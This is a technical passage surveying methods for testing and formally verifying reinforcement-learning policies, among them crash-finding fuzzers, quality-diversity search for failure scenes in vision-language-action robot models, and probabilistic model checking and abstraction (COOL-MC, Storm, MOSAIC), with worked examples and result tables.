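A fuzzer that keeps moving one vehicle by a few centimetres can record hundreds of "unique" crashes, because any difference in the starting input or the path makes a crash count as a new one. Mazouni and colleagues argue that testers should look for varied failures rather than as many failures as possible, partly because the variety gives some idea of how much of the policy's behaviour the tests have covered.

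Kang and colleagues measured variety by sorting the crashes into clusters, once by their inputs and once by what happened during the run. On CARLA, the 291 crashes that MDPFuzz found fell into two clusters of behaviour. SeqDivFuzz found only 77 crashes, but they fell into an average of 8.4 clusters. Crashes from the diffusion model averaged 10.4 clusters, and those from random testing averaged 6.2. An engineer would have learned more about the different ways this car can crash from any of these three methods than from MDPFuzz.

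The rankings change from task to task, though. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz, random testing and MDPFuzz each produced between 13 and 16.4 clusters of behaviour, while the other three methods produced only two each. Varied inputs don't guarantee varied behaviour. SeqDivFuzz had the most varied inputs on that task, with eight clusters, but its crashes fell into only two clusters of behaviour.

The clusters seem to correspond to different kinds of failure. Kang and colleagues looked at example crashes from two clusters on BipedalWalker and found that the robot had lost its footing at low speed and fallen forwards in one cluster, and had failed to recover its balance and fallen backwards in the other. However, they examined only a few examples, and the number of clusters depends on how the algorithm separates them.

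The fuzzers found crashes from almost entirely different starting inputs, so Kang and colleagues recommend using more than one, for example MDPFuzz for speed and QDFuzz for variety.

A fuzzer's crash ratio is not the policy's failure rate, as the example of the delivery robot on ice showed. On CARLA, 15.19% of MDPFuzz's tests ended in a crash, compared with 3.81% of SeqDivFuzz's, a fourfold difference for the same policy in the same simulator. When measured beforehand, that policy had failed on 7.2% of random inputs. Random testing had a crash ratio of 6.61%, close to that rate, as expected from a method that doesn't favour some inputs over others. The diffusion model (7.92%) and CureFuzz (6.33%) came about as close, but both steer their choice of inputs, so nobody could have relied on that in advance.

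### Repairing the policy and predicting crashes

Engineers can use the crashes to train the policy further. Kang and colleagues tried this on BipedalWalker because training in CARLA would have taken more than a month. They mixed 10,000 steps from crashing runs with 90,000 ordinary ones, gave the crash steps ten times the weight, and continued training. Then they ran each fuzzer on the retrained policy for another 12 hours.

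Each row in the next table is a policy, and the middle columns show how many crashes each of three methods found in it. The original policy's counts are lower here than in the main comparison.

| Source of the crashes used for retraining | Found by random testing | Found by MDPFuzz | Found by QDFuzz | Failure rate on 1,000 random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 4,399 | 8,952 | 2,418 | 1.6% |
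| Random testing | 4,044 | 6,763 | 1,179 | 2.6% |
| MDPFuzz | 3,927 | 7,203 | 983 | 1.3% |
| QDFuzz | 5,062 | 11,702 | 1,414 | 1.9% |
| Diffusion model | 5,613 | 10,323 | 2,487 | 1.3% |
| CureFuzz | 6,502 | 11,291 | 1,023 | 1.7% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 3,629 | 8,353 | 496 | 1.6% |

After a policy was retrained on crashes found by QDFuzz, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes in it than in the original policy, but MDPFuzz found 31% more and random testing found 15% more. The policy had got better at handling the situations QDFuzz tends to produce and worse at handling others. A developer who checked the retrained policy only with QDFuzz would have missed the decline.

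Small differences in the last column may be due to chance, because 1.6% of 1,000 inputs is only 16 failures. But the column does show that retraining can replace old failures with new ones. The policy retrained on QDFuzz crashes failed on 19 of these inputs, 15 of which the original policy had handled correctly.

Random testing covers far more inputs, so it is probably the better guide to how the policies would perform in general. In random testing, three of the six retrained policies improved and three got worse. Retraining on the crashes found by SeqDivFuzz produced the largest improvement, 17.5%, although SeqDivFuzz had found only 85 crashes in this part of the study. This retraining also reduced the number of crashes that every other method found. Kang and colleagues attribute this to SeqDivFuzz dropping runs that resemble earlier ones. That explanation is plausible but not established,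 because the evidence comes from one policy and one task.

The other use is a runtime monitor, a program that runs alongside the policy and warns of a coming crash. Kang and colleagues trained a classifier on the last 25 steps before each crash and a random 25-step stretch of each successful run. It correctly classified 93% to 100% of crashes, whether they came from the same fuzzer or a different one. It raised false alarms on at most 5.16% of successful runs, and usually on fewer than 1%.

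These figures probably overstate how well the monitor would work in use. Crashes made up 30% of the data, so a program that never raised an alarm would have been right 70% of the time. In use, this policy crashes in about 16 of 1,000 runs, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about ten false alarms alongside at most 16 correct ones. The robot may also already be toppling over in the last 25 steps before a fall, and a warning at that point could come too late to help.

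### Testing large robot policies

The policies discussed so far are small networks, each trained for one task. Many robotics researchers now work with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate", and output the movements of a robot arm. The largest vision-language-action models have billions of parameters, and researchers often build these models from ones already trained on huge collections of images and text.

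In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language-action models on ten simulated pick-and-place tasks. Their method, Q-DEG, keeps the instruction the same and searches over 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, camera and light, and some of the colours. If a change means the instruction no longer matches the scene, for instance by moving the bowl away from the plate, the program shifts the objects back just far enough to make it match again.

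Q-DEG is a quality-diversity search that takes its measurements of behaviour from the model's internal activity at the start of a run, so the tester doesn't have to choose them. This relies on the assumption that scenes which produce different activity will test the model in different ways. Q-DEG runs each scene four times and looks for scenes in which the model sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds. One success proves that the task is possible, so no second policy is needed to check this. However, the search doesn't count scenes in which the model fails all four times, even if a better policy would have succeeded easily, and those may be the most serious failures.

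Zhao and colleagues tested Q-DEG, random variation around the normal scene, and a search for failures alone, each with 3,200 runs per model. The models succeed in 96% to 98% of runs in the normal scenes, but the searches found hundreds of scenes in which the models sometimes failed. On two of the models, the failure-only search found about as many of these scenes as Q-DEG, though its scenes were more alike. Q-DEG found more on π0.5, the most robust model. Sampling widely at random worked badly on the weaker models. One of them, π0-FAST, failed so consistently in the sampled scenes that none counted as a scene where it failed only sometimes.

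They then retrained each model on its own successful runs in the difficult scenes. On Q-DEG scenes held back from training, the success rate of π0.5 rose from 38% to 82%, but in the normal scenes it fell from 98.4% to 95.6%, or from eight failures in 500 runs to 22. π0-FAST improved less on the held-back scenes, from 54.8% to 56.1%, and lost more in the normal scenes, from 96.8% to 89.6%. Its success rate on the scenes from random variation rose from 29% to 49%. Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how often the robot will encounter such difficult scenes.

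Crash ratios cause the same confusion here as they do with small policies. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested the model GR00T-N1.6 on picking up objects. It failed in 35.6% of random scenes and in 65.3% of the scenes selected by the paper's search. The abstract describes this as a drop in the success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%, but the model was the same and only the scenes differed. The study also offers more evidence that novelty is a poor guide to failure. Selecting scenes only for their difference from earlier ones gave a failure ratio of 36.5%, barely above random. The gain came from a simple classifier that learned from earlier runs which objects and positions were likely to cause failures.

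Running these models takes a lot of computing. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used more than 580 GPU hours for 78,604 simulated runs of seven models, or about 27 seconds per run. Most of those models were small. The larger models tested in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) took between 210 and 270 seconds per run, although the study's extra measurements may account for some of that time. At 235 seconds per run, the 3,200 runs in the Q-DEG budget would take about 209 GPU hours, and the 359,301 tests that MDPFuzz ran on BipedalWalker in 12 hours would take more than two and a half years on a single GPU.

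## How a probabilistic model checker computes a policy's failure probability

A probabilistic model checker accounts for all possible runs together, unlike the search methods described so far. For a model with finitely many states, it first builds the Markov chain that the policy induces, then computes the probability of failure from it.

PRISM and Storm are two widely used model checkers. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes Storm as a fast, decade-old tool that users can control from Python, the usual language for machine learning. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source program that connects Storm to a trained policy.

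### Writing the model and building the chain

An engineer first writes the environment down as an MDP, usually in PRISM's modelling language. A model consists of variables and commands. Each command names an action, states when that action is available and lists its possible results with their probabilities. For the delivery robot, let the variable s be 0 at the start, 1 on a clear path, 2 on ice, 3 after delivery and 4 after a crash. The commands are then:

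```
[drive] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
[drive] s=1 -> 0.999:(s'=3) + 0.001:(s'=4);
[drive] s=2 -> 0.95:(s'=3) + 0.05:(s'=4);
[back]  s=2 -> 1.0:(s'=0);
```

Here s' is the value of s after the step. The last command lets the robot turn back from the ice.

COOL-MC uses this description to build only the part of the model that the policy can reach:

1. Begin with the initial state.
2. Feed the state to the policy and read off its action.
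3. Find every next state to which this action can lead, and add it to the chain with its probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new state until none is left. Don't go beyond states in which the requirement is already decided, such as a crash.

The robot's policy picks "drive" at the start, which adds the clear path and the ice to the chain. It picks "drive" again in both places, which adds delivery and the crash. It never picks "back", so the chain doesn't include that command.

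COOL-MC uses only the network's outputs, so the number of layers and neurons doesn't limit it. Gross and Spieker point out that methods that analyse the inside of a network scale badly with its size. If the network picks an unavailable action, such as a repair that costs more than the remaining budget, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The computed probability then applies to the deployed system only if that system follows the same rule.

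### Solving the chain

Let xₖ(s) be the probability of failing within k steps from state s. It is 1 in every unsafe state. In all other states,

x₀(s) = 0 and xₖ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. To fail within k steps, the system has to move to some next state and fail from there within k − 1 steps. The formula averages over those next states according to their probabilities.

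| State | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.0059 |
| Clear path | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Ice | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Delivered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The value for the start is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, the same as the sum over the failing runs. The recursion doesn't list individual runs, so it also works when runs are long. If every state has two possible next states, there are about 10³⁰ runs of 100 steps, but the recursion takes only 100 passes through the chain.

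Without a deadline, k drops out and each state has one linear equation:

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′).

Unsafe states again have the value 1. The solver must also set x to 0 in every state from which failure is impossible. Otherwise the equation for "delivered", where the robot stays put, would be x = x, and any number would satisfy it.

In the robot example, x(clear) = 0.001 and x(ice) = 0.05, so x(start) is 0.0059 once more, because every run ends after two steps. The equations become more useful when runs can go round in circles. Suppose that the operator retires the robot with probability 0.001 after each delivery and otherwise sends it out again. Then

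x(start) = 0.0059 + 0.9941 × 0.999 × x(start),

which gives x(start) = 0.0059 / 0.0068941, or about 0.86. A robot that meets a limit of 0.01 per delivery will probably crash at some point in its working life.

The solution gives a failure probability for every state, so it shows which states are dangerous. Gross and colleagues checked a policy for Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent slides across ice towards a Frisbee. Under this policy, the agent falls into the water with probability 0.18, and it can fall in from only one square.

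### A policy for maintaining three bridges

In *COOL-MC*, a later paper that shares the tool's name, Gross (2026) examines a policy that plans the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). Every year, the policy chooses no work (which costs 0 units), minor repairs (1 unit), major repairs (2 units) or replacement (4 units) for each bridge. The budget is 10 units for every four years.

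The full MDP has 156,579 states and 50,915,203 transitions. The policy's chain has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, which is 18% of the states but less than 0.5% of the transitions. Most of the reduction comes from keeping only the combination of repairs that the policy picks in each state, where the MDP allows up to 63.

| Event within 20 years | Probability | States in the chain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
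| A bridge fails | 0.0355 | 27,856 | 51.1 s |
| A bridge becomes critical | 0.1191 | 13,766 | 20.1 s |
| A bridge becomes poor | 0.3616 | 5,174 | 6.5 s |
| The budget runs out | 1.17 × 10⁻⁶ | 27,033 | 56.6 s |

The chains differ in size because COOL-MC stops exploring once the event being checked has happened. A bridge usually becomes poor long before it fails, so the chain for becoming poor is much smaller than the chain for failure.

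Simulation can't easily match model checking on failures as rare as the one in the last row, where the budget runs out. A tester would need about 2.6 million random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that failure even once, compared with 83 runs for a bridge failure.

Gross also re-solved the model after changing the policy's inputs. When the year given to the policy was always one of the last four, the failure probability rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754. Gross concludes that the policy has learned to spend less on maintenance towards the end, because a bridge collapse after year 20 doesn't reduce its reward. A few thousand simulated runs would also have revealed this increase, but only if someone had thought of the same experiment.

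None of these numbers describes real bridges. Gross took the transition probabilities for conditions 4 to 7 from an earlier publication and made up the rest.

### Very small probabilities

Solving millions of equations directly takes too much time and memory, so model checkers usually approximate the solution. They start with a value of 0 for every safe state and apply the equations repeatedly, which moves the values up towards the solution. A simple rule is to stop when a pass changes no value by more than, say, 10⁻⁶, but the values can still be far from the solution at that point.

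Suppose that at each step a patrolling robot crashes with probability 10⁻⁸, is withdrawn from service with probability 10⁻⁵, and otherwise carries on. The probability that it ever crashes is 10⁻⁸ / (10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵), or about 0.001. The solver's first pass raises the estimate from 0 to 10⁻⁸. That change is below the stopping threshold of 10⁻⁶, so the solver stops and returns 10⁻⁸. The true probability is almost 100,000 times higher. Stopping early underestimates the risk because the estimates approach the solution from below.

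A proven error bound prevents this. The solver can run a second calculation that starts at 1 in every state from which failure is possible and moves downwards. The true probability always lies between the two estimates, so the solver can stop when they are close enough together. In the example, the gap is 0.99999 after the first pass and takes about 1.4 million passes to fall below 10⁻⁶.

The gap also has to be small compared with the answer. Gross (2026) writes in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that Storm's results hold up to a small numerical error, and allows a margin of 10⁻⁴. That margin hardly matters for a probability of 0.82, but it is 85 times the probability that the bridge budget runs out. The bridge model has an advantage because its state includes the year, which only moves forward. No run can return to an earlier state, so a solver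 can work backwards from the last year in a single sweep and needs no stopping rule.

### How much of the risk is avoidable

A high failure probability may be due to the task and not the policy. A model checker can find out by solving the full MDP for the best possible policy. In each state it takes the action with the lowest risk:

x(s) = minₐ Σ Tr(s, a, s′) · x(s′).

Two more case studies make this comparison. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), another paper named after the tool, checks a policy that orders blood platelets for a regional blood bank. Platelets keep for only about five days, so ordering too many wastes them, but ordering too few endangers patients. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a model built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients to check a policy that chooses doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood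 pressure.

| Failure | Trained policy | Best possible policy |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails within 20 years | 0.0355 | 0 |
| Platelets run out within 100 days | 0.029 | 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A sepsis patient dies | 0.1249 | 0.1249 |

The sepsis policy has by far the highest failure probability, but no policy could achieve a lower one in this model. A fuzzer would have recorded many deaths, but they would not show that the policy takes unnecessary risks. The bridge and platelet policies have lower failure probabilities, but better policies could avoid almost all of that risk.

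The sepsis policy may be untrustworthy even though it reaches the optimum. In 93.4% of states, the input that most influenced its decision was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, an approach that may fail outside the model.

The comparison is also limited in practice because it requires solving the full MDP, which COOL-MC is meant to avoid by building only the policy's Markov chain.

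### Explaining why a policy breaks its limit

If the computed probability is above the limit, an engineer will want to see how the failures happen. A counterexample can show this. Here, a counterexample is a set of failing runs whose total probability is above the limit.

Han and colleagues find the smallest such set with the kind of algorithm that finds the shortest route on a map. Each transition with probability p gets the length −ln p. Adding these lengths along a run is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable failing run is the shortest route to an unsafe state. For the robot, the route to a crash over ice has length 2.30 + 3.00 = 5.30, and the one along the clear path has length 0.11 + 6.91 = 7.01. The algorithm lists routes from shortest to longest and stops when their total probability exceeds the limit. With a limit of 0.005, the set contains both routes.

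In larger models, the list soon becomes too long to read. A state in the bridge chain has about eight possible next states on average. If all eight were equally likely, a particular ten-year run would have a probability of about one in a billion, and a counterexample to a limit of 0.01 would need more than ten million runs. Real transitions aren't equally likely, so the true number could be much smaller, but even a thousand runs would be too many to read one by one.

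The probability of a specific kind of failure is often more informative than the overall failure probability. For the platelet policy, Gross used the "until" operator to compute the probability that the stock stays at five units or more until it runs out. This probability was 0.015, compared with 0.029 for all shortages. About half of the shortages therefore come from a sudden jump in demand, and the other half follow a period of low stock in which staff could still react.

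### State explosion in numbers

Gross and colleagues measured how quickly the chains grow. In their collision-avoidance task, an agent and two moving obstacles share a grid of n × n squares. Each of the three can be on any of the n² squares, so there are n⁶ combinations of positions. Using a laptop with 8 GB of memory, they queried the model checker for the expected number of steps before a collision.

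| Grid | States in the chain | Transitions in the chain | Building | Solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 52 min | 4 min |
| 11 × 11 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 65 min | 5 min |
| 12 × 12 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 110 min | failed |

Making the grid two squares wider and longer tripled the number of states, and the tool failed. A 20 × 20 grid would have 64 million states. Adding a third obstacle to the 10 × 10 grid would multiply the number of states by 100, to 100 million. At the speed in the table, building that chain would take about three and a half days, even with enough memory.

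Building only the policy's part of the model shrinks some models much more than others. For the platelet policy, it reduced 1,684,220 states to 5,209, or 0.3%. In the collision task, the chain still contained 93% of the states, presumably because the obstacles move everywhere regardless of what the agent does. However, the transitions on the 10 × 10 grid fell from 119 million to 29 million, which allowed the checker to produce an answer instead of running out of memory. In the sepsis model, all 717 states remained, and the transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045.

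The saving shrinks further if the policy picks its actions at random, because the chain must then include every action it might take. In a similar task with moving obstacles, Gross and Spieker compared the chain for the most probable actions with the chain for all possible ones. The number of states grew from 625 to 15,625, and the computing time from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes. Both chains gave a collision probability of 0.84, but using only the most probable actions isn't reliable in general, as their result for Crazy Climber showed.

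*Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) presents a model checker that runs on graphics processors, and reports that it can handle larger models than Storm and PRISM. The paper applies it to full MDPs to decide when a system should switch from a learned controller to a simpler backup. A faster solver would save COOL-MC little time, since solving took only 7% of the total time on the 10 × 10 grid, but a solver that needed less memory might have solved the 12 × 12 grid.

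The chains in the 2026 case studies are much smaller than these. The largest, a variant of the bridge model with a budget of 11 units, has 27,987 states. The studies used models small enough to solve in full for comparison, so the smaller chains don't mean that the tool has become weaker. However, the studies provide no evidence that the method can now handle bigger tasks than it could in 2022.

### What the method requires

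COOL-MC needs a complete model that lists every possible next state and its probability. A driving simulator such as CARLA is not enough, because it produces one next state at a time. The model must also supply whatever the policy observes. In the sepsis study, each of the 716 patient states stands for a group of similar patients, and COOL-MC translates it into the 47 measurements that the network takes as input. For a policy that drives using camera images, the model would have to supply an image for every state.

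States and actions must be discrete, so the modeller must divide continuous quantities into steps or use the abstractions described in the next section. Whole-number quantities may also need to be scaled down or capped. In the platelet model, one unit represents four real ones, and daily demand is capped at 20 units. On Wednesdays, the busiest day, the original distribution gives demand above 20 a probability of roughly 1 in 10,000. Excluding that demand makes little difference to a shortage risk of 0.029, but the figure of 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the best possible policy is so small that it depends heavily on the cap.

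Finally, the policy must be memoryless, meaning its action depends only on the current state. This excludes a treatment policy that uses how a patient's condition changed over the past day. Gross suggests adding the relevant history to the state, but this brings back the state explosion problem. If a model has 1,000 states and the policy uses the last four, the enlarged model can have up to 1,000⁴ (one trillion) states.

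### Policies written by language models

Since COOL-MC needs only a network's outputs, it can check networks that were never trained. Gross, in his work on weight-space programming, had two large language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write all the weights of small policy networks as plain numbers. Each language model received the PRISM model and the requirement. If Storm found that the network broke the requirement, the language model received the computed probability and tried again. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) checks language models that choose the actions themselves.

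In 18 runs on three tasks, every network reached the best possible probability on the first attempt. The tasks were small, with at most 16,496 states in any model. Their descriptions are public, so the language models may have seen them before.

In one test, a taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The language model then corrected the network using a list of optimal actions, which raised the share to 98.4%, but the new network met the requirement with probability 0. Its few remaining mistakes were on the taxi's route, whereas most of the earlier ones had been in states the taxi never visited. After one round of feedback from Storm, the probability returned to 1.

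Gross also took six networks written for the simpler task of completing two jobs and checked them on three jobs. All six had completed two jobs with probability 1. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The two-job check could not have revealed this difference because its model ends as soon as the second job is done.

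## Sound abstraction of continuous states

COOL-MC needs a finite set of states, but speeds and positions are continuous. A policy may act differently at any two of the infinitely many speeds between 10 and 11 metres per second. If a car always started in the same state, with a few possible outcomes per step and a fixed deadline, it could reach only finitely many states, and a model checker could solve the resulting chain. But engineers usually want a guarantee for a whole range of starting states, such as every speed between 26 and 32 metres per second, which can't be checked one by one.

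Abstraction methods group continuous states into regions and treat each region as a single state of a smaller model, but states in the same region can carry different risks.

### Merging two states of the delivery robot

Suppose an engineer merges the delivery robot's clear and icy states into one state, "on the path". The robot now moves from the start to this state with probability 1. From there it crashes with probability 0.001 if the path is clear and 0.05 if it is icy, so the merged state's crash probability is given as a range, 0.001 to 0.05. A model whose transition probabilities are ranges like this is an interval MDP.

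To get an upper bound on the crash probability, the model checker uses the worst value in the range, which gives 0.05. This bound is correct, but it is more than eight times the true probability of 0.0059. The operator can't use it to confirm that the robot meets the requirement of "at most 0.01", even though it does.

The merged state needs a range because a single probability may not be correct for every route into it. Here, every robot reaches the path in the same way, so it would be enough to use the average of the two probabilities, weighted by how often each kind of path occurs, which is 0.0059. If a second road led to the same merged state and was icy half the time, the right average for robots arriving from there would be 0.0255. The range covers both values.

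Splitting the merged state back into clear and icy restores the exact answer, because each part has only one crash probability. With continuous quantities, splitting rarely removes all the uncertainty, because each smaller region still contains infinitely many states, though their probabilities are usually closer together.

An abstraction is sound if it includes every behaviour of the original model. For a policy in a known environment, this requires four things:

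1. Every possible starting state lies in one of the starting regions.
2. For every state in a region and every action, the true next state lies in the region that the abstraction gives as the successor.
3. Every probability range includes the true probability for each state in the region.
4. A region counts as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe.

### Regions in which the policy picks one action

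*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) applies this idea to neural-network policies with a method called MOSAIC. The method assumes that the policy always picks the same action in a given state and that the laws of motion are known and deterministic. Randomness comes only from faults. In the experiments, the system accidentally executed each action twice with probability 0.2.

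MOSAIC's regions are boxes, which give each variable a lowest and a highest value. The program works as follows:

1. Take a box of states, beginning with those that cover the starting states.
2. Cut it into smaller boxes, in each of which the network picks the same action everywhere.
3. For each smaller box, compute one box that contains every next state after a single execution of the action, and another for a double execution.
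4. Repeat with the new boxes until the deadline, but don't continue from a box that overlaps the unsafe states.

For the second step, MOSAIC adds a layer to the network whose output is negative when the network picks a particular action and positive when it doesn't. It calculates a lower and an upper bound on this output over the box. The network picks the action everywhere in the box if the upper bound is below zero, and nowhere in it if the lower bound is above zero. Otherwise MOSAIC cuts the box in half across its longest side and tries again, until the answer is clear or the pieces reach a minimum size.

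The result is an ordinary MDP. Its probabilities come from the faults, and its choices represent uncertainty about which of the smaller boxes the system is in. If xₖ(R) is the bound on failing within k steps from region R, the model checker computes

xₖ(R) = maxⱼ [0.8 · xₖ₋₁(Rⱼ after one execution) + 0.2 · xₖ₋₁(Rⱼ after two)],

where Rⱼ runs over the smaller boxes in R. This is the calculation for finite models with an added maximum, which assumes that the system is always in the most dangerous of these boxes.

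Bacci and Parker tested policies with three layers of 64 neurons on two balancing tasks. The pendulum task has two state variables, angle and angular velocity, and the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart has four. Computing bounds for up to seven steps took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. The pendulum model had up to about 160,000 abstract states.

MOSAIC gives a separate bound for each part of the starting range, which shows where the policy is provably safe. It can also refine the result by splitting the starting boxes whose bounds are too high and recalculating from there. After 50 such steps, the pendulum model had grown to about 225,000 states, and MOSAIC had found new safe areas.

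### Why boxes grow

A box stores the range of each variable but not how the variables are related. Suppose a robot is 4 to 5 metres from a wall and moves at 1 to 2 metres per step. It backs away for one step, then returns for one at the same speed, so it ends up where it started.

After the first step, the distance is between 5 and 7 metres. Only a fast robot can be 7 metres away, but the box no longer contains that information. For the second step, the program must allow for a robot that is 5 metres away and moving at 2 metres per step, which would end up 3 metres from the wall. It must also allow for one that is 7 metres away and moving at 1 metre per step, which would end up 6 metres away. The new range is 3 to 6 metres, three times as wide as the true one. If any distance below 3.5 metres is unsafe, the abstraction reports a possible failure, although the robot never comes closer than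 4 metres.

This growth is called the wrapping effect. Manganaris and colleagues attribute much of the error in early work on neural-network controllers to boxes and to errors that compound when a program alternates between analysing the network and analysing the environment.

An octagon avoids the error in this example because it also bounds the sums and differences of pairs of variables. After the first step, it still keeps distance minus speed between 4 and 5. The second step subtracts the same speed, so the calculated distance is again between 4 and 5 metres.

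### Policies that choose actions at random

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the approach to stochastic policies. MOSAIC's second step fails for these policies because the probability of an action usually changes slightly from one state to the next, so no region contains only states with the same probabilities. The 2022 method therefore gives each action a range of probabilities and builds an interval MDP. The policy's choices are the only source of randomness in this version.

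Its regions are polyhedra, shapes with flat sides, and the engineer fixes the directions the sides may face. Boxes and octagons are special cases.

For each region, the program first finds the highest and lowest value of each logit, the score that the network's last layer gives an action. The hidden neurons complicate this because each one outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Mixed-integer linear programming handles them by giving each neuron a variable that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't. Once these variables are fixed, the rest of the network is linear. A policy with two hidden layers of 64 neurons needs 128 of these variables, and the program solves two optimisation problems per action in every region.

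The policy turns its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function. Dividing the top and bottom of the usual formula by the exponential of zⱼ gives

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − zⱼ)),

where the last sum leaves out action j. The probability of action j therefore rises with its own logit and falls as any other logit rises. To find an upper bound, the program combines the highest logit of action j, written uⱼ, with the lowest logits of all the others, written lᵢ:

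pⱼ ≤ exp(uⱼ) / (exp(uⱼ) + Σ exp(lᵢ)), with the sum over i ≠ j.

The lower bound uses the lowest logit for j and the highest for the others. Suppose the logit for "brake" lies between 1 and 2 and the logit for "accelerate" between 0 and 0.5. The probability of braking is then at most e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88 and at least e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.5) = 0.62. The true range may be narrower, since the two extreme logits may occur in different states. The paper's formula for the upper bound has 1 − lᵢ in place of lᵢ, presumably a misprint. In this example it would give 0.73, which is too low if the two extreme logits occur in the same state.

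If the range of probabilities for any action is wider than a threshold φ, the program splits the region. To save time, it first samples 1,000 random states there. If an action's probabilities in these states differ by more than φ, the program can split the region without solving the optimisation problems. It uses the same samples to choose the direction and position of the cut, aiming to separate states where the action is likely from those where it is unlikely. A minimum size prevents very thin slices.

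Next, the program computes a successor region for each action and repeats the whole procedure until the deadline. Where the motion is non-linear, it divides the motion into small pieces and encloses each in a simpler shape.

### Solving for the worst case

A model checker solves the interval MDP backwards from the deadline, as it would an ordinary MDP, but it also has to choose a probability from every range. For an upper bound, it picks the combination that makes failure most likely, provided the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the bound on the probability of later failure is 0.01 after braking and 0.2 after accelerating. With the ranges above, the worst case gives accelerating its highest probability, 0.38, and braking the remaining 0.62. The bound for the region is then 0.38 × 0.2 + 0.62 × 0.01, or about 0.08.

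Bacci and Parker prove that the result is never too low. If pₖ(s) is the true probability of failing within k steps from state s, and R is any region that contains s, then

pₖ(s) ≤ xₖ(R).

The proof works step by step. With no steps left, the inequality holds because a region that contains an unsafe state counts as unsafe. Now suppose that it holds for k − 1 steps. The state s lies in one of the pieces of R, and the policy's true probabilities at s lie within that piece's ranges, so they are one of the combinations the model checker considers. Every action leads from s into the corresponding successor region, whose bound is at least as high as the true risk from the next state. With the true probabilities, the calculation would therefore give at least pₖ(s), and the worst combination can't give less. (The proof printed in the paper takes the top of every range at once. Those values can add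 up to more than 1, but using the policy's own probabilities avoids the problem.)

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the probability of failure. If the bound is 0.008, the policy meets a limit of 0.01 from every state in the region. If the bound is 0.3, the true probability could be anything from 0 to 0.3, so the policy may still meet the limit. Bacci and Parker note that choosing the smallest probabilities from the ranges doesn't necessarily give a lower bound.

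### What the 2022 method could check

Bacci and Parker used three tasks. In the first, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing. In the second, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and the policy either accelerates or brakes. The third is the pendulum, where the policy chooses among three actions. The policies had two hidden layers of 32 neurons for the ball task and 64 for the other two.

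The table shows some of the results on a four-core desktop computer. "Merging" means that the program replaced a new region with an earlier one if the earlier one completely contained it.

| Task and deadline | Regions | φ | Merging | Abstract states | Bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 20 steps | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Ball, 20 steps | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 6,273 | 0.0 | 33 min |
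| Ball, 20 steps | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 min |
| Car, 7 steps | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Car, 7 steps | Rectangles | 0.33 | Yes | 10,702 | 0.084 | 85 min |
| Car, 7 steps | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Pendulum, 6 steps | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 min |

The first two rows have the same policy, starting states and deadline. With octagons, the method proved that the ball can't stop bouncing within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 from rectangles came entirely from the abstraction. Some rectangles had grown so large that they contained most of the other states the policy visited and overlapped the unsafe ones.

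More flexible shapes don't always help. For the car, Bacci and Parker also tried shapes with directions chosen to follow the boundary between the policy's two actions. With φ at 0.33 and merging, these shapes gave a bound of 0.47, compared with 0.084 for rectangles and 0.078 for octagons. They suspect that the custom shapes grouped large areas together, which overlapped the unsafe states.

The deadlines of 6 to 20 steps were typically the longest the method could handle within a three-hour limit. For comparison, the fuzzers described earlier evaluated the walking robot over 300 steps. Building the abstraction took most of the three hours, and solving it took much less.

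### False alarms and the cost of precision

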